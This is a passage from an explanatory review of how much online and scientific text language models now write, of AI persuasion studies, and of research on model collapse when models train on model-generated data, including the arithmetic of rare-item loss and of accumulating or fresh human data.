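The gap between 33 and 10 percent for English pages is more puzzling, since both teams used the same free detector, Open Pangram, on crawls a month apart, though they set it up differently. In the Pew study, the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. In Visokay and colleagues' study, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5 percent of bilingual ones, presumably nearly all by mistake. Visokay and colleagues corrected for these false alarms and for model-written pages it missed. In benchmark tests, the detector caught 72 percent of English texts written entirely by a model, but only 36 percent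 of those in other languages.

Missed pages alone can't explain the gap. If a detector catches 72 percent of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, a result of 10 percent implies a true share of about 13 percent. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about two-fifths of the archive, which probably raised their figure. They give an interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for the web as a whole, but the disagreement with Pew suggests that the real uncertainty is much larger. Their second detector, added as an independent check on English pages, did hardly better than chance on web pages by their own estimate, so the result depends mainly on one detector.

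Estimates of the trend also differ. Graphite finds that the AI-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the share among all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. The share may have levelled off among articles while other kinds of page, such as those of small businesses, caught up. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5 percent of pages on the least-linked sites contain AI text, compared with 11.6 percent on the most-linked ones. A developer who prefers well-known sites would therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

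Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites resembled one another more in meaning than other sites did, but that months with more AI text did not have significantly more false statements. With 33 monthly samples, the study could have missed a modest effect. An overall error rate also doesn't distinguish scattered mistakes from one mistake repeated on many sites, and a later model is much more likely to learn the repeated mistake.

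Crawlers also miss most social media. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that models wrote about 2.5 percent of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024.

### Scientific papers and Wikipedia

The highest estimate for any kind of writing comes from medicine. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) conclude that 89 percent of biomedical papers from December 2025 contain some text that a model wrote or edited. They based this on word frequencies rather than a detector. For each of 379 words that had become unusually common since ChatGPT's release, they extended the 2018–2022 trend to predict how many papers would have contained the word without language models.

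The word "these", for example, was expected to appear in 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50 percent. Even if every abstract that a model edited contained "these", models must have edited at least a quarter of the abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, since (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25. Because models edit abstracts at the same rate whether or not they would already have contained the word, models must have edited at least a quarter of all abstracts. If the calculation uses a well-chosen group of words instead, almost every edited abstract contains at least one of them, and the lower bound comes close to the true share.

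*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Its detector flagged 11.2 percent of articles in JAMA Network Open in March 2025, up from between 0 and 2.2 percent in the months before language models became popular. But it flagged only 40 percent of the papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model, so it misses much light editing. The 89 percent figure counts a paper even if a model touched up only one paragraph. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models contributed to 68 percent of random 255-word passages from discussion sections and 32 percent of those from methods sections.

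The evidence from podcasts complicates this method, because researchers may have started to use the words ChatGPT overuses, and the calculation would then count their own writing as a model's. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small compared with direct editing. Anderson and colleagues' results support that expectation, since use of the words rose less in speech than in scientific writing. Still, word counts become a less reliable sign of who wrote a text as people pick up more words from models.

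Invented references are a better marker, because a person rarely makes one up by accident. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that by August 2025, 0.27 percent of citations in papers on PubMed Central, a biomedical archive, referred to works that don't exist, about 8,140 that month. The share was 1.91 percent on SSRN, a repository popular with social scientists. Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, which looks more like careless checking than wholesale fabrication. An invented reference is also a false claim about the world, unlike a fashionable verb, and an author who leaves one in has presumably accepted that the work exists.

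Wikipedia seems to contain relatively little model-written text. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates that language models have had an effect of about 1 percent in certain categories of article. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that a detector flagged 178 (6 percent) of the 3,078 articles that participants in the organization's programmes had created since 2022. English Wikipedia banned AI-generated articles in March 2026 (Çelebi, 2026, *Wikipedia officially bans AI-generated articles*). Neither a detector nor the ban can catch a false belief that an editor took from a chatbot and put in her own words. Wikipedia's demand for sources is a better defence, provided that the source does not repeat the chatbot's mistake.

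### What reaches the developers?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they may train on some users' conversations, and OpenAI says it has also trained on ratings. Measurements of the web don't capture either source of training data.

The route through public text is less certain than the web figures might suggest. OpenAI crawled the web for GPT-6 Astra until May 2026, when machine-written pages were already common, but developers filter what they collect. Visokay and colleagues measured what a crawler finds, which may differ considerably from the text a model is trained on. How such text affects the model is a separate question.

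### Why a borrowed word says little about belief

Someone can switch from "cup" to "mug" without changing any of her beliefs. Both words are correct, so she has no reason to resist the change and will never find evidence against it. A belief, however, can conflict with what she already knows or later sees. It can also spread without changing anyone's vocabulary, as when the museum visitor writes about the Monday closing in her own words. The podcasts show that models' output reaches people and alters what they produce, but not whether beliefs spread in the same way.

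Experiments on persuasion come closer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models argued for positions on British policy in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Immediately afterwards, people agreed with the position 12.9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who had chatted about something unrelated. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 answered. The difference had shrunk to 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

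Studies with shorter follow-ups find that more of the effect remains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of it remained after one month. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a dialogue with an AI raised people's intellectual humility, and the gain had not faded after two weeks. But humility is a general attitude toward one's own opinions, not a belief about the world. Many other studies, including *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), measure belief only right after the conversation, so their results don't show whether the change lasts.

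Everyday beliefs could fade faster or more slowly than political ones. People keep hearing arguments about policy from other sources, which may push them back toward their old views. The museum visitor hears no such arguments about Mondays, but she may forget. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested single conversations with models that were trying to persuade. Most users ask for help, not an argument, but they come back often, and repeated contact might sustain an effect that fades after one conversation.

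To enter the loop, however, a belief only has to last until its holder writes it down. If the visitor publishes her post the next day and forgets about the museum a month later, a crawler can still find the post. In an experiment described in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants wrote a post as if for social media, talked with a model about a conspiracy theory, and then wrote another post that reflected their current view. A developer's crawler would collect only such posts, not the belief ratings that most persuasion research relies on.

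False claims seem to spread this way about as easily as true ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuasion depended strongly on how many checkable claims the persuader made. People's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of those claims that were false.

### What would show the complete loop?

A full demonstration of the loop would follow one trait from a model to people and from those people into a later model. The trait should be rare in other sources, so that its origin is clear. When writing or speaking without a model's help, people who have met the trait in the model's output should show it more than similar people who haven't. A later model trained on their text should show the trait more than an otherwise identical model trained on the other group's text. The training data must also exclude anything the first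 model wrote, because otherwise the trait could pass directly from one model to the next.

No study mentioned so far meets this standard. Glickman and Sharot never trained a second network on data from the people their first one had influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* looks for signs of the loop in records of real ChatGPT conversations, but doesn't trace a particular belief into a later model.

Researchers have followed "delve" further than any other trait, and it did not complete the loop. The word spread from ChatGPT to podcast guests, but GPT-5's revisions of scientific abstracts contain it less often than the originals do. Yakura and colleagues attribute this to changes that OpenAI made in response to the word's reputation. If they are right, developers can interrupt the loop for a trait they have noticed, but traits that nobody is looking for might still complete it.

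Yakura and colleagues' game could be used for a small version of the missing test. Some participants learned "mug" from the chatbot and others learned "cup", by chance. Researchers could train two copies of a language model, one on each group's later descriptions, and see whether the copies differ in the same way. The same design would work for beliefs if the chatbot mentioned a closing day instead of a mug.

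Showing that the loop has already happened outside the laboratory would be harder. Invented references are promising to trace because each one is so specific. But if a later model produced a false reference that had appeared in published papers, it might have learned the reference from those papers or generated it independently because it shares the earlier model's tendencies. To find out, someone would have to retrain the later model without those papers, and only the developers could do that for commercial models.

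## Why does training on model output lose rare items first?

A new model trains on a finite sample of an old model's text, so it can miss the museum's yearly archive evening, just as a reader of 100 posts can. If the old model mentions the evening in one text out of 10,000, a developer who collects 10,000 of its texts to train the new model may get none that mention it.

### The arithmetic of disappearance

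Let p be the share of texts that mention the evening. A random text leaves it out with probability 1 − p, so n independent texts all leave it out with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this probability is about 37 percent.

When an item's probability p is small, its chance of vanishing in one generation depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of mentions in n samples. That chance is about 1 in 22,000 for an item with ten expected mentions and 90 percent for an item with 0.1.

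In pure resampling, each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training text, and the next model learns only from a sample of its output. If the evening turns up twice in a sample of 10,000 texts, it will appear twice as often in the next model's output as it did in the first's. If it doesn't turn up at all, it can't appear in any later model's output, because later models have no other source of text.

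The average frequency nevertheless stays the same. A sample contains n × p mentions on average, so the expected share in the next generation is again p. Chains that lose the evening are balanced by chains in which it becomes more common:

| Generation | Chains that have lost the evening | Average mentions in the remaining chains | Average mentions in all chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.6 | 1 |
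| 2 | 53% | 2.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 3.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 84% | 6.3 | 1 |
| 50 | 96% | 27 | 1 |

A developer with a single chain will probably lose the evening by the second generation, even though the average over all chains shows no loss.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that under pure resampling one item eventually fills the whole sample. The chance that a given item does so equals its original frequency, which is 1 in 10,000 for the archive evening. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the same result for language models that train only on model output. Rare items start to disappear in the first generation, but it can take many generations for one item to fill the sample. With 10,000 texts per generation and two items that start out equally common, a standard formula from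 population genetics gives an average wait of about 14,000 generations.

Chance affects rare items more because their counts vary more in proportion to their size. If an item is expected to appear 10,000 times, its count typically varies by about 1 percent from one generation to the next. The variation is about 10 percent for an item expected to appear 100 times and about 100 percent for an item expected to appear once. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) give this as a possible reason why rare words become regular faster than common ones.

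Collecting ten times as much text would almost certainly keep the archive evening for another generation. But items a tenth as common would then face the same 37 percent risk of being lost, and there are many of them. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe web text as having a few facts that appear very often and a majority that appear rarely.

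### How low temperature removes the less common option

Sampling drift changes frequencies in both directions. A low temperature always moves them in favour of whatever is already common.

A temperature of τ raises the odds between two options to the power 1/τ, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them and a temperature of 0.8 raises them to the power 1.25. Suppose a model gives Monday nine times the probability of Tuesday as the closing day. At a temperature of 0.8, the odds in its output are 9^1.25, or about 16 to 1. If the next model learns these odds exactly and also generates at 0.8, they become 31 to 1. After five generations, they are about 800 to 1, and Tuesday's share has fallen from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

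This change in the odds depends only on the temperature, not on chance, so a larger sample wouldn't prevent it. At a temperature of 1, the odds would stay at 9 to 1, and above 1 they would become more even.

Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, such as 95 percent, and discards the rest. In the example, Monday's probability is 94 percent after one generation, so Tuesday remains available. After the second, it would be 97 percent, so nucleus sampling would keep only Monday and the model would never produce "Tuesday" again.

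Real models apply these settings to each word or piece of a word, not to whole facts, so the effect on a fact depends on how the model phrases it. The calculation also assumes that the next model learns its training text perfectly.

### How a prior can rescue a rare item

In pure resampling, a learner who has never met an item gives it a probability of zero. A Bayesian learner may not. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied learners who hear an object named N times with a mixture of two words. If x of the names are the first word, the learner estimates that word's probability as

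(x + α/2) / (N + α)

The number α describes the learner's prior. With a small α, she expects people to use one of the two words nearly all the time, but thinks it equally likely to be either one. With a large α, she expects people to use both words about equally often.

The estimate follows the retention rule from the mixed chains of people and models, with a retention of N / (N + α) and a pull toward an even split. If the learner names objects with these probabilities and the next person learns from her, the chain is mathematically the same as a model of genetic drift with mutation. In that model, each generation of genes is a random sample of the previous one, and a copy occasionally mutates into the other variant. The learner's prior acts like mutation because it can bring back a word that has disappeared.

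How often a missing word reappears depends on α. Suppose a learner hears ten names and the second word isn't among them. If α is 0.2, she gives that word a probability of 1 percent, and there is a 9 percent chance that it appears among the ten names she passes on. If α is 10, she gives it 25 percent, and the chance is 94 percent. One word will therefore usually dominate for long periods when α is 0.2, while both stay in use when α is 10.

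Reali and Griffiths tested both possibilities with people. In the first experiment, 30 students learned names for six objects, each with its own mixture of two words, and then named each object ten times. On average, they roughly reproduced the mixtures. For example, when a word had made up three of an object's ten names in training, they used it 3.6 times. Only six students stuck to one word for each object.

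In the second experiment, ten chains of five students did the same task. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had a single name. So a tendency that was too weak to show clearly in one generation eliminated one word of each pair within four.

In the third experiment, people watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more. The first person in each of ten chains saw nine flips land one way and one the other. In nine chains, the predictions moved back toward an even mixture, so the rare outcome became common. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails. The next person therefore saw only tails, and the predictions in that chain stayed extreme, presumably because people concluded the coin was not normal.

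Blythe (2011) points out in *Neutral Evolution* that the exact match with genetics depends on several assumptions, including a specific form of prior and learners who each learn from one teacher in a single batch. But many models of copying share the broad result that every variant except one eventually dies out unless there is mutation, which allows several to coexist.

The three forces affect a rare item differently:

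| Force | Average frequency across many chains | Effect of a larger sample | Can a lost item return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling drift | Stays the same | Slows the loss | No |
| Pull of a prior | Moves toward the prior | Slows the pull | Yes, if the prior includes it |
| Low temperature | Falls | None | No |

The condition in the middle row is hard for a language model to meet. A model that has learned about many museums might suggest an archive evening at one it knows nothing about, but it is very unlikely to guess the correct date.

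### The experiment that made model collapse famous

In the best-known study of model collapse, published in Nature in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues define it as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data, so that later models represent reality less accurately. In early collapse, models lose information about rare events. In late collapse, their output resembles the original data very little and often has much less variety.

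"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" names three sources of error. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples and is the same as sampling drift. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as a bias in gradient descent, and would remain even with unlimited data. The two functional errors act somewhat like a prior, since they make some patterns easier to learn than others. The list doesn't include low-temperature sampling, although the paper's language experiment used a related method.

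One of their theorems extends the resampling result from separate items to measurements. Suppose each generation calculates the mean and variance of a sample, then draws the next sample from a bell curve with those values. With a fixed sample size, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, even though each estimate of it is correct on average. As with the archive evening, the average over all chains differs from what happens in nearly every chain.

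Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) with another 64, then trained the next model on the continuations. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

The measure of performance was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Training on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity on them from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations trained only on model output lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a loss of 20 to 28 points, but either way they still did far better than the original model did before training on the articles. When each generation also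 trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles, the loss was minor.

The later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but they also produced some that it would almost never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Many outputs contained repeated phrases, so the researchers tried discouraging repetition, but this made the later models worse.

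The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from sampling drift, because the models didn't sample their output at random. They used beam search, which in this case kept the five most likely continuations at each step and chose among them at the end. Like a low temperature, beam search removes unlikely text no matter how large the sample is. But the prompts in every generation came from the original articles, which probably kept the models closer to their starting point than they would have been in a chain without human text.

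### Ten generations of two larger models

The experiment by Guo and colleagues shows in more detail what disappears. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, two models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each, and began with 50,000 passages from a public text collection. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They ran each condition five times, for ten generations each time. By default, they used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling that kept 95 percent of the probability.

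When 50 grammatical constructions were divided into four groups by frequency, the rarest group had kept 32 percent of its original diversity by the tenth generation, and the most common group had kept 88 percent. Inversions such as "said Anna" after a quotation, rhetorical questions, and sentences of the form "the more, the merrier" were among the first to disappear. Simple sentences with a subject, verb and object survived throughout. The number of different words in Llama 2's output fell by half, from about 28,400 to 14,200.

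Guo and colleagues argue that constructions which depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappear early because language models handle grammar better than the practical use of language. They say ordinary model collapse can't explain this order because it predicts uniform degradation. But sampling drift and low temperature would both remove rare constructions first, and more common constructions did survive longer, with a correlation of 0.73. Separating the effect of rarity from that of context dependence would require comparing constructions that are equally common but depend on context to different degrees.

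Drift alone is unlikely to have caused most of the loss. Suppose a construction appears in only one passage in 1,000. There would be 50 examples in the first generation, and the chance of losing all of them to resampling within ten generations would be about 1 in 5,500. Rhetorical questions are surely more common than that. Randomly discarding 30 percent of the passages in each generation, which strengthens drift, also made almost no difference to the diversity of constructions. Temperature made a clear one:

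| Temperature | Diversity of constructions after ten generations | Share of verb forms that were regular |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.61 bits | 92% |
| 0.8 | 3.14 bits | 87% |
| 1.0 | 3.52 bits | 81% |

The verbs also show the effect of a prior. At the start, 62 percent of the English verb forms were regular. Rare irregular forms disappeared first, and "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation. "Went" lasted much longer, but by the tenth generation the models sometimes wrote "goed". Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. A rare regular form can return after it disappears because the model can build it from the rule, but "wrung" has to come from an example or from what the model learned earlier.

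Guo and colleagues say the models' loss of rare forms closely matches human data. The slopes for models and people were similar, at −8.0 and −7.2. This is better evidence of a match than the figure of 0.94 they give for the fit, which a caption in the paper describes as the fit of a curve to the models' own results.

They also treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as a sign that the vocabulary narrowed. The exponent describes how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word downward. At 1.07, the tenth most common word is about a twelfth as frequent as the first, and at 0.82 it is about a seventh as frequent. A lower exponent therefore normally means frequencies are more even, which is the opposite of what narrowing suggests. The number of different words is easier to interpret.

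### Did structure increase before it collapsed?

The result Guo and colleagues consider most important concerns compositional structure, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event in the same grammatical pattern. In Llama 2's output, the score for this structure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. On a separate test of whether the model could interpret new combinations of familiar parts, accuracy rose from 34 to 39 percent and then fell to 21 percent. Mistral's results followed a similar pattern.

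The score rose before it fell, which suggests that retraining does more than remove information. Iterated learning offers an explanation. Learners first replace irregular patterns with rules, which makes the language more systematic. If nothing discourages ambiguity, they then lose useful distinctions too, as Kirby's learners did.

The early rise might simply have come from the first few generations cleaning up messy web text. To test this, the researchers started another set of chains with text from an artificial grammar that had no irregular verbs and always expressed the same role in the same position. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33.

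This result does not rule out cleaning, although they conclude that it does. The rise was only 0.02, a third of the rise with natural text, and the five ordinary Llama 2 runs differed by up to 0.04 in the tenth generation. The control is much stronger evidence for the later fall than for the early rise, and cleaning may explain much of the rise in the main experiment.

### What a filter can keep

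Guo and colleagues also tested whether choosing which passages to pass on would preserve structure. They compared keeping every passage, keeping a random 70 percent, and keeping the 70 percent that a larger model rated highest. The ratings were based on whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

| After ten generations of Llama 2 | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% |
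|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional structure (0.41 at the start) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations (34% at the start) | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Diversity of constructions | 3.14 bits | 3.21 bits | 4.28 bits |

The quality filter also worked when a model from a different family judged the text, so the result didn't depend on a judge scoring text like its own more highly.

The researchers compare the filter to the need to be understood, which preserved structure in Kirby's experiments with people. They acknowledge that the judge was not a conversation partner. The judge never had to act on the text, and the writing model got no feedback on whether its text had been understood. A simpler explanation is that the judge rejected garbled passages, which would also have raised the scores. The experiment shows that selection for useful text protects structure, but not that communication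 is the reason.

A filter can only choose among passages the model has written. It would probably keep an accurate passage about the archive evening if the model still wrote one. Even with the quality filter, the number of different words fell by about a fifth.

These results come from five runs per condition with small models. The researchers estimate that some of their 95 percent intervals contain the true value only 81 to 83 percent of the time. They measured constructions and compositional structure only in English. Larger models might retain more or change more slowly, but nobody has tested that with this design.

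### Can one generation predict the next six?

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, show that much of the outcome of a ten-generation run can be calculated from single generations. This is useful because running all ten generations for every possible setting takes a lot of computation. They used small models that generate images or points on a plane. Each generation trained on 128 examples, some fresh and some from the previous model, and a small share of the original data belonged to a rare group.

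Zhang and colleagues first ran a few short chains to see what typical training sets look like. For each number of rare examples a training set might contain, they then trained separate models once and recorded how often those models produced the rare group. This gave them the probability of moving from any count to any other. Applying these probabilities six times gave the chance that a chain would lose more than half of the rare group's most typical examples. Ferdinand and colleagues had used a similar calculation for people's choices of words, but Zhang and colleagues also ran the full chains to check forecasts they had fixed in advance.

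For nine of ten types of model, the forecasts missed the observed risk by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, an image-generation method called DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. Its output developed new distortions in every round, so a model in the sixth round behaved differently from one in the first, even with the same number of rare examples. The forecasting method therefore requires learners whose behaviour stays roughly the same from one round to the next. When the researchers changed DDIM's procedure so that fewer distortions built up, the error fell to 4.9 points.

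Exact counts also mattered. In a simpler simulation, treating the number of rare examples as a whole number instead of a smooth bell curve reduced the average error from 1.85 points to 0.49. A smooth curve poorly represents the difference between one example and none.

An experiment began with pictures of T-shirts and bags, of which 20 percent were bags. The researchers added random noise to the model's output before training on it again. After six rounds, a classifier still identified more than 20 percent of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The noise had made some T-shirts look enough like bags to be counted as bags, and had made typical bags less typical. Counting posts about special museum evenings could mislead a developer in the same way if posts about vague or invented events replaced those about the real one.

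Nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work for language models. An image model that produces two kinds of clothing has only one rare group to count, but a language model has millions of rare facts, and training on one fact can affect others.

### Is the fact missing from the model or only from its output?

A model may never mention the archive evening because it never learned about it, or because other answers are always more likely. Badhe and colleagues describe how both can happen. During training, a rare fact causes few adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and later training on more common material can overwrite them. The model may also do well in training by learning a generic answer. If it learns that someone born in eighteenth-century France was probably a peasant, it will often be right without knowing anything about the particular person. Even when the weights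 contain a fact, methods such as nucleus sampling can exclude it during generation.

The experiments with chains of Llama 2 and Mistral mostly measured output. Every generation began with a fresh copy of the original model, so losses in the weights did not carry over from one generation to the next. A construction that vanished from the training text might have returned if someone had asked the model to use it. In a chain that passes on the weights as well as the text, later training could gradually overwrite what the first model had learned.

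A researcher could tell the two cases apart by asking about the archive evening directly and measuring the probability that the model gives to the correct date. If that probability is clearly higher than for other dates, the model has retained some information, even if the date never appears in its output unprompted. If all dates are equally likely, the model has probably lost the fact or never learned it.

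The distinction matters less for a new model trained from scratch only on the old model's text. If the old model mentions the evening in one text out of a million, and the developer collects 100,000 texts, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them mentions it. The developer could reduce the risk by asking the old model about museum events in particular, but would first have to know that they were worth asking about.

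## How much human data keeps models from degrading?

A developer who has kept the old training text can train the new model on that text and the old model's output together, which researchers call accumulation. Under replacement, she uses the output instead of the old text. Either policy can also include a steady share of fresh human data, which people produce in each generation from sources other than model output. In most of the cases researchers have studied, accumulation stops errors from growing without limit, but models need fresh human data to keep getting closer to the truth.

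### Why errors stop growing when data accumulate

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed a chain of linear regressions, which fit straight-line relationships to noisy data. Each model generates the outcomes from which the next one learns. The squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the new data replaces the old, but stays below a fixed limit if the new data is added to the old.

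The reason is easiest to see when the models only have to learn an average, such as the average time people spend in the museum. The first estimate comes from 100 real visits, and chance makes it slightly wrong, with a mean squared error of V. The first model then generates 100 imaginary visits that vary as much as the real ones but are centered on its estimate. Their average differs from that estimate by a new chance error of the same typical size.

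- Under replacement, the next model adopts the new average. Each generation adds V, so the error after n generations is n × V.
- Under accumulation, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data, so its chance error moves the estimate by only 1/n as much. The squared error therefore rises by V/n². The total is V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times V.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a policy in which the nth model trains on n times as much model output but no older data. Each generation then adds V/n to the error, so the total error still grows, but slowly. Accumulation therefore helps both by increasing the amount of data and by keeping the old data.

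| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 V | 2.9 V | 1.55 V |
| 100 | 100 V | 5.2 V | 1.63 V |
| 1,000 | 1,000 V | 7.5 V | 1.64 V |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit. In *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026), Amin, Bie and colleagues prove the limit for averages with almost no assumptions about the data. They also point out that a model trained only on the first batch would have an error of V. In this example, the synthetic data don't help, and accumulation only limits the harm.

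Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained the models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write as many stories as the original collection contained. When the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, later models got steadily worse at predicting text like the original stories. Later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old ones. Replacing the old stories still made models worse when the researchers enlarged the synthetic collection to match the size of the accumulated one.

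GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the experiment shows that old data keep a chain close to its starting point even when people didn't write those data.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error kept rising, though more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

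### When accumulation is not enough

In the museum visits example, small chance errors cause small changes in the model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that accumulation keeps a wide range of models that behave this way from degrading, even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero, provided each generation's sample is large enough. The required sample size grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of generations.

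They also construct models that learn well from real data but for which accumulation fails. In one case, the real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model is almost perfect, but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. When it generates the next batch, there is a fixed chance that at least one value lands there, however large the batch. The next model trains on this batch together with the original data, and can fit them best by putting an extremely narrow spike on the stray value, which makes it badly wrong about everything else.

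Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and doubt that such a failure could occur without abrupt jumps of this kind. They think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. Their counterexamples still show that keeping the original data is not always enough.

A more ordinary failure can occur before training begins. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies analyses that first select the variables that seem relevant and then train a model on those alone. If model-generated labels have ranked an irrelevant variable above a relevant one, more data of the same kind only make the estimate of that wrong ranking more precise. The final model cannot use a variable dropped at this stage. The paper's data concerned gene activity, but developers of language models also select text before training, and might lose a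 subject from their training data in a similar way.

### Why researchers disagree about whether models collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern error on real data: under one, any increase is collapse, while the others require a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. Four concern the model's output: less variety, missing rare items, missing or blended groups, or content unlike anything in the original data. The last concerns how much a model improves with additional data.

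These differences have led researchers to opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and Koyejo, who co-wrote the review, also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so they are parties to the dispute, but the example supports their point about definitions.

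The same disagreement about what counts as collapse arises with pure accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a model to have avoided collapse if its error stays below 1.64 V. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, agree with the mathematics but require the error to shrink to zero as data accumulate, so they consider the same model to have collapsed.

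Another contradiction comes from different assumptions about the synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Barzilai and Shamir explain that this analysis covers a single round of training, in which some of the data come from a source that differs from the real one. If a tenth of the records are synthetic and overstate museum visits by 30 minutes, the average will be three minutes too high no matter how many records the developer collects, because all the synthetic records share the same error. In the accumulation example, errors were equally likely to go in either direction, so more data could average them out.

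Average error is also a poor measure of whether a model retains rare facts. A language model could lose every mention of the archive evening and still predict ordinary text as well as before. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare items seriously, though they argue that predictions of future models becoming useless rest on unrealistic experiments.

### How far does a steady share of fresh data go?

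Turgeman and Tirer study a learner that keeps all its earlier data and receives a new batch each round. Part of each batch is real and part is generated by the latest model, and the learner can't tell which is which. For each batch, they multiply the fraction that is real by the batch's share of the whole collection. The estimates converge on the truth if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit.

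If every batch is the same size, any fixed share of fresh data is enough for the estimates to recover fully. Even 1 percent works, because 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit. The share can also shrink slowly, for example in proportion to 1 divided by the logarithm of the round number, which leaves about 11 percent after 10,000 rounds. But if it shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the round number, which leaves 1 percent after 10,000 rounds, the estimates never fully recover.

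Convergence can be extremely slow, however. Halving the squared error of an average eventually requires the following increase in data:

| Synthetic share of each batch | Increase in data needed |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times, as with real data alone |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10^15 times |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

Simulations began with 20 real values and added ten values per round. The squared error initially rose by 25 percent when the synthetic share was 90 percent, and by 62 percent when it was 99 percent. This early rise may matter more than the eventual error for language models, because they have gone through few generations. Turgeman and Tirer also calculated the benefit of recognizing and discarding synthetic data. With a million values, 90 to 95 percent of them synthetic, doing so was like having about 1,000 times as much real data. The benefit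 is limited when less than half of each batch is synthetic.

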